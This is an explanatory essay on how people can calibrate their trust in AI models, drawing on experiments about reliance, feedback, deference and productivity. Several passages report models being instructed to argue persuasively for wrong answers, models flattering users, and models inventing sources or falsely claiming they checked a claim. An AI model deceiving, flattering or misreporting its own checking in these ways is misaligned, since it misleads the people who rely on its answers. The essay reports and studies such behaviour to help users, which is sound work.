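Someone who knew that the chatbot was right half the time should have ignored it whenever they had any view of their own. But participants didn't know that the researchers had tampered with a well-known assistant, and nobody in the first two studies learned whether an answer was right. Under Bayes' rule, a participant who was 65% sure of an answer, and reasonably thought that ChatGPT got 90% of such puzzles right, would have been correct to switch to its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people can adjust to an assistant's reliability only when they find out whether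 answers are right.

Since about half of the chatbot's answers were right, people with AI in Study 1 must have got about 51% of all the puzzles right on average, more than people without it. The other two studies show a similar pattern.

| Group | Right without AI | Right with AI, correct about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
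| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The figures without AI in Studies 2 and 3 come from one puzzle per person, so the differences are rough estimates. Still, based on the gains and losses in Study 1, access to the chatbot would have helped overall as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The film experiments, in which people with AI stopped answering "I don't know", had a worse outcome because the model was almost always wrong.

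The better criticism is that people didn't check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the answer must be wrong. This check takes a few seconds and needs no outside source. In Study 3, some participants received 20 cents for each right answer, the chance of a further prize, and immediate feedback. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and they also followed right answers slightly more often. Many of the people who accepted wrong answers were therefore probably able to spot them. But the same participants received both payment and feedback, so the study can't show which one made the difference, and the feedback also revealed that the chatbot was unreliable.

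Shaw and Nave's experiments are therefore good evidence that people accept wrong answers they could have caught, but much weaker evidence that people trust chatbots too much, because the chatbot was far less accurate than anyone had reason to expect. Our user can't check the post office's address by arithmetic, so for that claim only the weight they give the model's answer matters.

### When people don't know how the AI reached its recommendation

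Our user has at least tried to measure the model's reliability. Most people who see an AI's recommendation have no such figure. In July 2026, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, reported an experiment on what they do. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the recommendations.)

In one experiment, 377 people in the United States each viewed 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. An "AI Assistant" then answered "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and what its success rate was for each age group, while the other half learned nothing about it. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of a bonus.

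In 78.6% of the 60,252 cases, people didn't change their figure. The average change was seven percentage points towards the recommendation. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but following the AI every time would have given 76.3%, so people relied on it too little. Telling them how accurate the AI was made almost no difference to how they revised their figures.

The size of the changes also depended on the starting point in a way Bayes' rule doesn't predict. The AI answered "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so that answer should have multiplied the odds that someone was over 21 by 2.75. The last column below shows the result for typical starting points.

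| Before an "Over 21" recommendation | Average after it | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly sure the person is under 21 (2.5%) | 32% | about 7% |
| Slightly inclined to under 21 (about 45%) | about 53% | about 69% |
| Fairly sure the person is over 21 (70%) | about 70% | about 87% |

People who were nearly certain changed their estimates much more than they should have under the rule, and people who were unsure changed theirs much less. People hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with a view they already held fairly firmly. Under one of the rules that fitted these averages best, people treat "Over 21" as meaning only that the chance of the person being over 21 is at least 50%. They move part of the way to 50% if their own estimate is lower, and keep their estimate if it is already higher.

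Some of this behaviour may be sensible. Someone who gives 2.5% after a few seconds with a photograph is probably overconfident, and has good reason to suspect so when the AI disagrees. The Bayesian figures also depend on the AI's errors being independent of the participant's, which is doubtful when both are looking at the same face. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct Bayesian answer for someone who doesn't know how a recommendation is produced. The small changes by people who were unsure are harder to defend, especially for those who knew the AI was right 76% of the time.

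Participants here relied on the AI too little, while Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of its wrong answers. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The people judging faces had to commit to a figure first, and the AI gave them one line with no explanation. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to ask, probably when they were stuck, and received a worked answer. A user who has written a note is closer to the people judging faces, and should worry more about revising too little on the claims they are unsure of.

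### Should a better source replace your reasons or add to them?

Bayes' rule treats the model's answer as evidence to add to the user's own. Philosophers who study expert testimony disagree about whether a lay person should do this. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends "pre-emption", the view that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. On this view, a person may treat a source as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the question out themselves. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that an authority can be an object as well as a person, so the theory could in principle cover an AI model.

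In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) argues that experts are advisors. Their testimony may be very strong evidence, but a person should always weigh it with everything else they know.

In the formula, replacing one's own reasons means starting from 50%, so the model's answer gets 80%, its own reliability, whatever the user believed before. For a user who is 70% sure of Church Lane, Mill Lane becomes more likely either way, at 80% if the user replaces their reasons and 63% if they add to them. For a user who is 90% sure, replacing still gives Mill Lane 80%, but adding gives it only 31%, which leaves Church Lane more likely.

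The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do, but only gives its view some extra weight. They will make mistakes at the authority's rate when they end up agreeing with it and at their own higher rate when they still disagree, so they can match the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports this with studies in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time.

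Lackey replies that a person could do better still by following the authority except when they are certain it is wrong. Hexsel answers in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that being sure an expert is wrong doesn't make a lay person more likely to be right, and that such certainty often comes from ignorance of the subject. To see what this disagreement depends on, suppose a user faces 200 questions with two possible answers each. The user is 60% sure of their own answer on half of them and 90% sure on the other half, and the model is right 80% of the time on both halves.

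| Policy | Right answers if the user is calibrated | Right answers if "90% sure" means 75% right |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep your own answer | 150 | 135 |
| Always follow the model | 160 | 160 |
| Follow the model unless 90% sure | 170 | 155 |

Lackey's policy is better if the user is calibrated, but Hexsel's objection holds if the user is as overconfident as most people. Raz's argument depends on the person being less reliable than the authority whenever they disagree, which isn't true of someone who knows which of their own answers are good. The choice between the two views therefore depends partly on how well calibrated the user is, and the user's past notes can help to determine that.

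The main objection to replacing your own judgement with the model's is that it leaves you no basis for noticing an absurd answer. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and replies that such advice can show that the doctor isn't an authority. Lackey responds that the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows, so the patient must be weighing it against their own reasons. Replacement also gives strange results when the two sides agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises this kind of case against Zagzebski. In the example here, a user who was 90% sure of Church Lane and then learned that the model agreed would have to drop to 80%.

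The main objection to adding is that people weigh evidence with the same faulty judgement that made them need advice. Lackey's example is someone who knows they are bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If they weigh the colleague's opinion against their own biased impressions, they will probably do worse than if they simply accept it. Our user runs a similar risk if they enter 90% for every memory that feels vivid.

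More moderate versions of the two views give similar advice in practice. Hexsel defends a form of replacement, based on work by Constantin and Grundmann, in which people keep any evidence they have reason to think the authority ignored. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the adding view to AI systems that are more reliable than the user, and recommends deferring to them by default. Lange makes exceptions for when the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable source disagrees, or when the user has evidence the system probably didn't consider.

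Both versions let the user keep the neighbour's memory of the last class, because the model almost certainly never had access to it. They also give the same result for claims where the note reads "I don't know", since the user has nothing to replace or add. On the well-documented claims, the user's half-remembered reasons probably come from the same newspapers and websites that the model learned from. The user loses little by discarding them, unless the user remembers something first-hand, such as standing in the queue to vote.

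## Revising trust after the model is right or wrong

The user left the post office's street out of the report. When the county archive reopened, they checked all ten local claims against primary sources and found five right and five wrong. They had expected three errors, so they should trust the model less on local questions, but they need a way to decide how much less.

### Counting successes and failures

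A simple method is to treat the earlier estimate as if it were a record of past answers, and add the new results to it. Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial model. If the earlier estimate is worth *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and the new checks find *s* right and *f* wrong, then

new estimate = (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

The user's 70% estimate came from a test set in which the model got 14 of 20 questions right. Those questions were probably easier than the ones the user needs to ask, so the user can reasonably count them at half weight, as 7 successes and 3 failures. After one error, the estimate is 7/11, or 64%. After all ten checks, it is 12/20, or 60%.

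How far the estimate moves depends on how much evidence it stood for at the start.

| What the earlier 70% is worth | After one error | After ten checks, five right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 35% | 52% |
| 10 answers | 64% | 60% |
| 100 answers | 69% | 68% |

Suppose someone estimates that a model is right 70% of the time, then checks ten answers and finds five correct. Dropping the model after the first error would give one answer more weight than everything they knew before, and ignoring all ten checks would treat the estimate as beyond correction. If the true rate were 70%, five or fewer correct answers out of ten would occur about 15% of the time. That is too common to prove the estimate wrong, but it is still a reason to lower it.

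An error should lower trust in a reliable model more than a success raises it, so losing trust faster than gaining it is not a bias in itself. Starting from 7 successes and 3 failures, one more success raises the estimate by about 3 percentage points, and one more error lowers it by about 6. The difference is larger for the documented claims. If the user's 95% estimate is equivalent to a record of 19 successes and 1 failure, a success raises it by about 0.2 points and an error lowers it by about 4.5.

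The new estimate matters only if it changes what the user does. Since an error would lose the user 60 minutes, checking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above about 9%. The estimated chance of error for local claims rose from 30% to 40%, so they are still worth checking. For the documented claims, one error in six spot checks brings the total to 24 right and 2 wrong, an error rate of 7.7%, so the rest aren't worth checking. Two errors would bring it to 23 right and 3 wrong, or 11.5%, which makes the rest worth checking.

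The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If three of the five local errors came from the model confusing the village with its namesake, those three are closer to one piece of evidence about local history in general. Counting them once gives 12 right and 6 wrong, or 67%. But if the user's next questions are about the same village, the confusion will probably recur, and all three errors should count.

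### Whether a local error should lower trust in the other claims

Adding the ten local results to the record for documented claims would give 24 right out of 30, or 80%, which is much too low. The user already expected the model to be worse at local history, mainly because few people have written about it, and that reason doesn't apply to national elections.

Errors on local claims matter to the other claims if they suggest a fault that affects all of them. Suppose the user thinks there is a 5% chance of such a fault, such as a broken search tool. The model would get 80% of documented claims and 40% of local ones right with the fault, and the usual 95% and 70% without it. Bayes' rule then gives these results.

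| Local claims checked | Chance of a general fault | Expected accuracy on documented claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 94.3% |
| One, wrong | 10% | 93.6% |
| Ten, five right | 9% | 93.6% |
| Ten, two right | 81% | 82.8% |

Getting five out of ten right is only about twice as likely with the fault as without it, so the user's trust in the documented claims should barely change. Getting two out of ten right would be a strong reason to check some of them.

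The cause of an error can be more informative than the number of errors. If the model gives a wrong closing date because it relied on a poor local website, that is mostly evidence about its reliability on local history. An invented source, or a false statement that it had checked a claim, could occur on any topic and should lower trust more widely.

People seem to carry trust from one kind of task to another by habit. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI system for three tasks in varying order. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. After each of the ten questions in a task, participants saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

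A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That standard is strict, because all the answers appeared to come from one system, and its results on one task could be some evidence about another. But carrying over 3 or 4 points in 10 is a lot for unrelated tasks. In the example above, by comparison, the user's trust in local claims fell by 10 points and their trust in documented ones fell by less than 1.

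### Four experiments with and without feedback

The user could count successes and failures only because the archive supplied the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) examines how much people learn about a model's reliability with and without such feedback.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, it built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth,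 it always argued against the participant's answer.

The table shows how often people ended up with the advisor's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback after each answer | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
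| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, and the last question was one they felt unsure about. They followed the unhelpful model less than the helpful one, but 61% still adopted the unhelpful model's answer after seeing it fail four times in a row. They had noticed the failures, since they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

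The 128 students in Experiment 2 received no feedback, and the model's record made no difference. Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would notice some signs of unreliability on their own, such as the model contradicting something they knew.

Experiment 3 was a stricter test, because the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students followed the helpful model and 21% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful model and 48% followed the unhelpful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

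Everyone in that 67% gave up a right answer, so the result shows that people learned from the record but not that they ended up better off. Switching may still have been reasonable. If a student starts with a record worth one success and one failure, four right answers raise their estimate of the model's reliability to 5/6, or 83%. A student who really had a 95% chance of being right should have kept their answer. But across the experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The feedback had also just shown each student that two of four answers they had felt very sure of were wrong.

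Some students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint with the model's answer instead of having a conversation. They followed the model much less often than the students who had a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the helpful hints and 6% followed the unhelpful ones. Without feedback, 19% followed the helpful hints and 16% the unhelpful ones. Conversation made the model more persuasive, but in both formats people needed feedback to learn from its record.

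Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using adults recruited online. Everyone making decisions received feedback. Overall, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than the human advisors, possibly because the humans often couldn't explain the answer they had to defend, even when it was right.

Participants also sided with GPT-5 in 83% of its first disagreements, before they knew anything about its record. Their trust in the AI started high, and feedback mostly determined how far it fell. New users may therefore have more to learn about where to lower their trust in a model than about where to raise it.

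People who got no feedback sometimes resisted a false claim but didn't trust the model any less. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet those who had heard only false claims were no more sceptical at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. In the running example, a user who rejects 1968 as the school's closing date because of the neighbour's age shouldn't count it as the model's error until they have found the closure order.

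These rates probably don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers told the model to mislead people, it always disagreed in the last conversation, and nobody earned anything for accuracy. Five short conversations in one sitting are also very different from months of use. But the researchers assigned feedback at random, and it made a clear difference. This is good evidence that exposure to a model's errors isn't enough to teach people how often it is wrong.

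### Do people react too much or too little?

The best-known study of this question, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that people give up on algorithms too easily. Participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Seeing the algorithm perform made them less willing to use it, even when it did better than the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

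Biswas and colleagues found that people revise their trust in an AI too little after seeing whether its answer was right or wrong. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. They used the responses to calculate how many past answers each person's starting estimate was equivalent to, and therefore how much that person should revise it after each result. On average, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only 52% as far as they should have.

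A user who behaved like this would go from 70% to about 67% instead of 64% after one error, and to 65% instead of 60% after the ten checks. The true shortfall may be smaller, because people's answers to hypothetical questions only roughly measure how firmly they hold a belief, and random error in a benchmark usually makes the response to it look weaker.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn a good deal about an AI system's confidence if they get enough feedback. In their experiment, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. Each time, they saw the dots briefly, then the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the confidence figures and the feedback.

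The AI was right half the time in every group, but the chance that an answer was right at a given confidence level depended on the group. In the overconfident group, for example, the best rule was to accept an answer only when the AI's confidence was above 75%.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
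| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of people in that group failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the results and found that, in the overconfident group, people's general trust in the AI changed most after it had been confident and wrong. Those errors are the most useful evidence that the AI's stated confidence is too high.

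The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well in this experiment. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Most users won't have such a clear signal or 50 immediate corrections, so they will probably learn more slowly.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Dietvorst and colleagues recorded which forecaster people chose, and a small change in belief can reverse a choice. Suppose a user thinks the model is right 70% of the time and that they themselves are right 65% of the time. After two errors, the counting method lowers the model's figure to 58%. A user who moves only half as far, to 64%, has reacted too little to the errors but still stops using the model, because 64% is below their own 65%.

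The comparisons also differ. Losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person doesn't mean losing it faster than Bayes' rule allows. People may expect a program to repeat its mistakes and a person to learn from theirs, which would be a fair assumption for many simple programs. The participants in *Learning to Trust* may also have under-reacted to each result and still done well by the end, because small adjustments in the right direction add up over 50 trials.

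People who abandon a model too early stop seeing its answers, so they are less likely to discover their mistake than people who trust it too much, who keep using it and may eventually run into an error serious enough to notice. This is a good reason to retest a rejected model from time to time.

### Errors you notice mostly in your own field

Outside experiments, people learn that a model was wrong mainly by spotting the error themselves, and they spot more errors in subjects they know. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used models like ChatGPT, 68% had encountered hallucinations, 18% thought they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One participant wrote that they hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule them out.

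In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Ryser and colleagues take this as evidence that people adjust their trust to the situation. That may be true of many participants, but the survey didn't measure how often the model was wrong for each person, so it can't show whether anyone adjusted by the right amount. Some people lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination.

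The errors a user notices can mislead them. Suppose a user knows a lot about gardening and little about tax law. The model is wrong on 10% of their gardening questions and 30% of their tax questions, but the user spots 80% of the gardening errors and only 10% of the tax errors.

| Subject | Questions | Actual errors | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Tax law | 100 | 30 | 3 |

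The model makes three times as many errors on tax as on gardening, but it appears to be much worse at gardening because users can catch most of its mistakes there and miss nearly all of those on tax. A user who judged the model by the mistakes they noticed would stop asking about gardening and keep asking about tax.

If a user who knows gardening well notices eight errors in 100 gardening answers, the error rate was at least 8%, and somewhat higher if the user missed a few. Noticing no errors in an unfamiliar subject is almost no evidence that the model is reliable there. Without other information, the error rate in the familiar subject is a better starting estimate for the unfamiliar one than zero. The user should then adjust that estimate for how well documented each subject is and check a few answers against an outside source.

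The same problem affects the counts. If the user records only the errors they notice, the model will look slightly better than it is on familiar subjects and much better than it is on unfamiliar ones. Checking only suspicious answers makes it look worse than it is. The ten local checks avoid both problems because the user checked every local claim, including those that looked right.

### Feeling faster and being faster

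People can also misjudge how much a model helps them, even after months of using one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 experienced software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The study was run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one.

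| How AI changed the time per task | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted large time savings.

The developers had plenty of experience but no direct feedback on whether AI saved them time. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Finishing a task successfully with AI is evidence that the AI's work was usable, but not that it saved time.

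The measured slowdown is less certain than the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other developers, other projects or later models.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ranged from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group or slowed it down.

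More seriously, the experiment had lost the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

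METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Others ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, which made it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimated speedups from 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One estimate of 20% used deliberately high values for the missing work.

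Self-reports are easier to collect but less reliable. In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, and an increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. It is unclear from the survey whether they were rightly cautious about their own impressions or relied too much on the earlier trial.

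Our user can run a small version of the 2025 trial. For the next 20 claims of a similar kind, they could toss a coin to decide whether to research each one with the model, and record the total time it takes, including checks and corrections. Choosing the claims before tossing the coin prevents the user from saving the easiest ones for the model. Twenty claims would reveal only a large difference, but they would still be better evidence than the user's sense of how quick they were.

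### When the model changes

A track record describes a particular version of a model used with particular tools. A developer from the 2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that models had improved so much within months that a slowdown had become much harder to believe. The trial had just shown how unreliable impressions like this can be, but this one was still a good reason to test again.

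A new version can change how a model's errors look as well as how many it makes. GPT-4.5 backed down in 4.6% of conversations when it had to defend a false answer on the questions used in Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations on the same questions. It also flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-5's persistence could have misled a user who had learned to spot GPT-4.5's weak answers by arguing with it.

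When the model's version changes, the user should give the old record less weight and retest. Suppose the old version got 12 local claims right and 8 wrong, and the user cuts that record to a quarter, counting it as 3 right and 2 wrong. The new version then gets 9 of 10 fresh checks right.

| Treatment of the old record | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 21 / 30 | 70% |
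| Keep a quarter | 12 / 15 | 80% |
| Discard it | 9 / 10 | 90% |

How much of the earlier record to keep after a model changes is a matter of judgement. Keeping all of it would make the user slow to notice a real improvement, but discarding it would leave them relying on ten answers. They might keep half or more after a minor update and a tenth after a new generation of models. A discount also makes sense if a product gains or loses web search.

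Reusing the original 20 test questions makes versions easier to compare because the difficulty stays the same. The user should add some new questions if the answers have since appeared online or in conversations that the new version can look up. The ranking of topics by base rate will probably stay valid longer than the rates themselves. A better model may get many more local claims right, but it is unlikely to become more reliable on village schools than on national elections.

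### Keeping a log

The user needs a written record, because errors are easier to remember than the many correct answers. A spreadsheet with one row per checked claim is enough. The first two columns can be copied from the notes the user wrote before asking.

| Question type | Own view | Model's view | Model's confidence | Outcome | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, date | 1985 (20%) | 1968 | 16/20 | 1985, closure order | Version 1, search on |
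| Local, place | Church Lane (70%) | Mill Lane | 15/20 | Mill Lane, county archive | Version 1, search on |
| Local, number | Don't know | 23 pupils | 18/20 | 31 pupils, school register | Version 1, search on |
| Documented, date | Same date (90%) | Election date | 20/20 | Right, official results | Version 1, search on |
| Local, name | Don't know | First head teacher | 17/20 | Not yet checked | Version 2, search on |

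The outcome column should name the source, since another answer from the same model doesn't count as feedback. The user should also mark any claim they checked because it looked suspicious, and leave it out when estimating the error rate for that type of question.

Counting the outcomes by question type and version gives the successes and failures for the formula. Sorting the rows by the model's confidence shows whether its more confident answers are still right more often. The rows where the user and the model disagreed are the most useful for deciding whom to believe next time. If the user was right in four out of six local disagreements, they have some reason to stick with their own view on such questions, though six cases are too few to be sure.

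Users can also check their own calibration with the log. After recording about 70% confidence in 20 or 30 answers, they can see whether roughly 70% were right and, if fewer were, write down lower figures in future. They should leave claims out of all these counts until they have looked them up.

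## What helps people rely on models more accurately

Few people will keep a log like this. Employers, schools and software companies that want many people to use a model well usually look for something quicker, such as a warning under each answer, an interface that shows the model's uncertainty, or a training course. Most of these measures make people follow the model less often. A good one also improves discrimination, meaning that people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting a similar share of the right ones.

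### A test for any measure

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. A new warning cuts the share of wrong answers that people follow from 60% to 40%, but it also cuts the share of right answers they follow from 90% to 70%. The table shows the effect on 100 answers.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
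| Answers handled properly | 80 | 68 |

The warning stops people from following four wrong answers but makes them reject 16 right ones. The warning is worth having only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

When a warning lowers both rates by the same number of points, as here, that break-even ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right. The ratio is 19 for our user's documented claims, where that share is 95%, and 1.5 for the local claims, where the archive checks left it at 60%. The same warning could therefore be sensible for the local claims and harmful for the documented ones.

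A seller could truthfully advertise that this warning cuts overreliance by a third. Some researchers divide the share of right answers people follow by the share of wrong answers they follow, and that ratio also improves, from 1.5 to 1.75. But the difference between the two shares is still 30 percentage points, and people correctly accept or reject fewer answers overall. Anyone choosing a measure should ask for both shares and for the model's accuracy in ordinary use. Many experiments make about half of the advice wrong, which makes anything that increases caution look better. At 50% accuracy, this warning would not change the total number of answers people correctly accept or reject.

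An organisation can test a measure itself by showing it to a random half of its staff. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that staff accept, it needs about 95 wrong answers in each group, and more if each person judges several. If the model is right 80% of the time, that means about 475 answers per group. The organisation can use fewer by including extra errors in the test set and then recalculating the totals for the model's real accuracy.

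### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, randomly assigned 400 people to see advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group read an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

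Everyone answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars, first alone and then with the advice. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the share of those cases that people would handle properly at two levels of accuracy.

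| Advice on logic questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Handled properly, 50% right | Handled properly, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

All three measures reduced overreliance in at least some comparisons. With highlighting and unstated answers, people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, although these drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, both measures would do harm with a model that was right in 80% of disagreements.

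Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance. Bo and colleagues measured this with the ratio described above, but this result doesn't depend on the choice of measure, because both rates moved in the right direction. The evidence is still thin. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates.

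None of the measures improved appropriate reliance in the jar task, where people in the unstated-answer group had to finish the model's calculation themselves. In that group, the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Some people may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

Highlighting probably failed in part because it can mark doubt about wording rather than facts. A model can give a word a low probability because it could have stated the same fact in other words, but readers may take the red text as a sign that the fact is doubtful.

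People rated the plain advice as more helpful than any of the three altered versions, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would use none of them. The disclaimer may also lose its effect over time, because participants saw it for only a few minutes, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

Telling people in general terms to be careful helps less than one might hope. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to sort 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers made up the advice, which was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 45% before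 returning to 90%.

All participants learned beforehand that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. One group also read that people's intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group's final answers agreed with right advice 85.1% of the time and differed from wrong advice 55.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% and 54.0% for the other group. It got 79.2% of the images right, and the other group got 79.4%.

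Peters and Scharlau also measured how much better people told the two categories apart with advice than alone. The sceptical group improved by 0.85 on this measure and the other group by 0.89. The sceptical group gained less from right advice and was not clearly better protected from wrong advice. The instruction therefore slightly worsened performance, although the difference is so small that it may be fairer to say the instruction had no useful effect. In one of the four versions of the experiment, the sceptical group did better.

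This is probably because the instruction doesn't help people find the errors. They can follow it by doubting everything a little more, or by using whatever skill at spotting errors they already had. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer was just as general, but people saw it next to every answer, whereas the Paderborn participants read their instruction once at the start. Repetition may explain why the disclaimer worked better on the logic questions, but the tasks differed too much to be sure.

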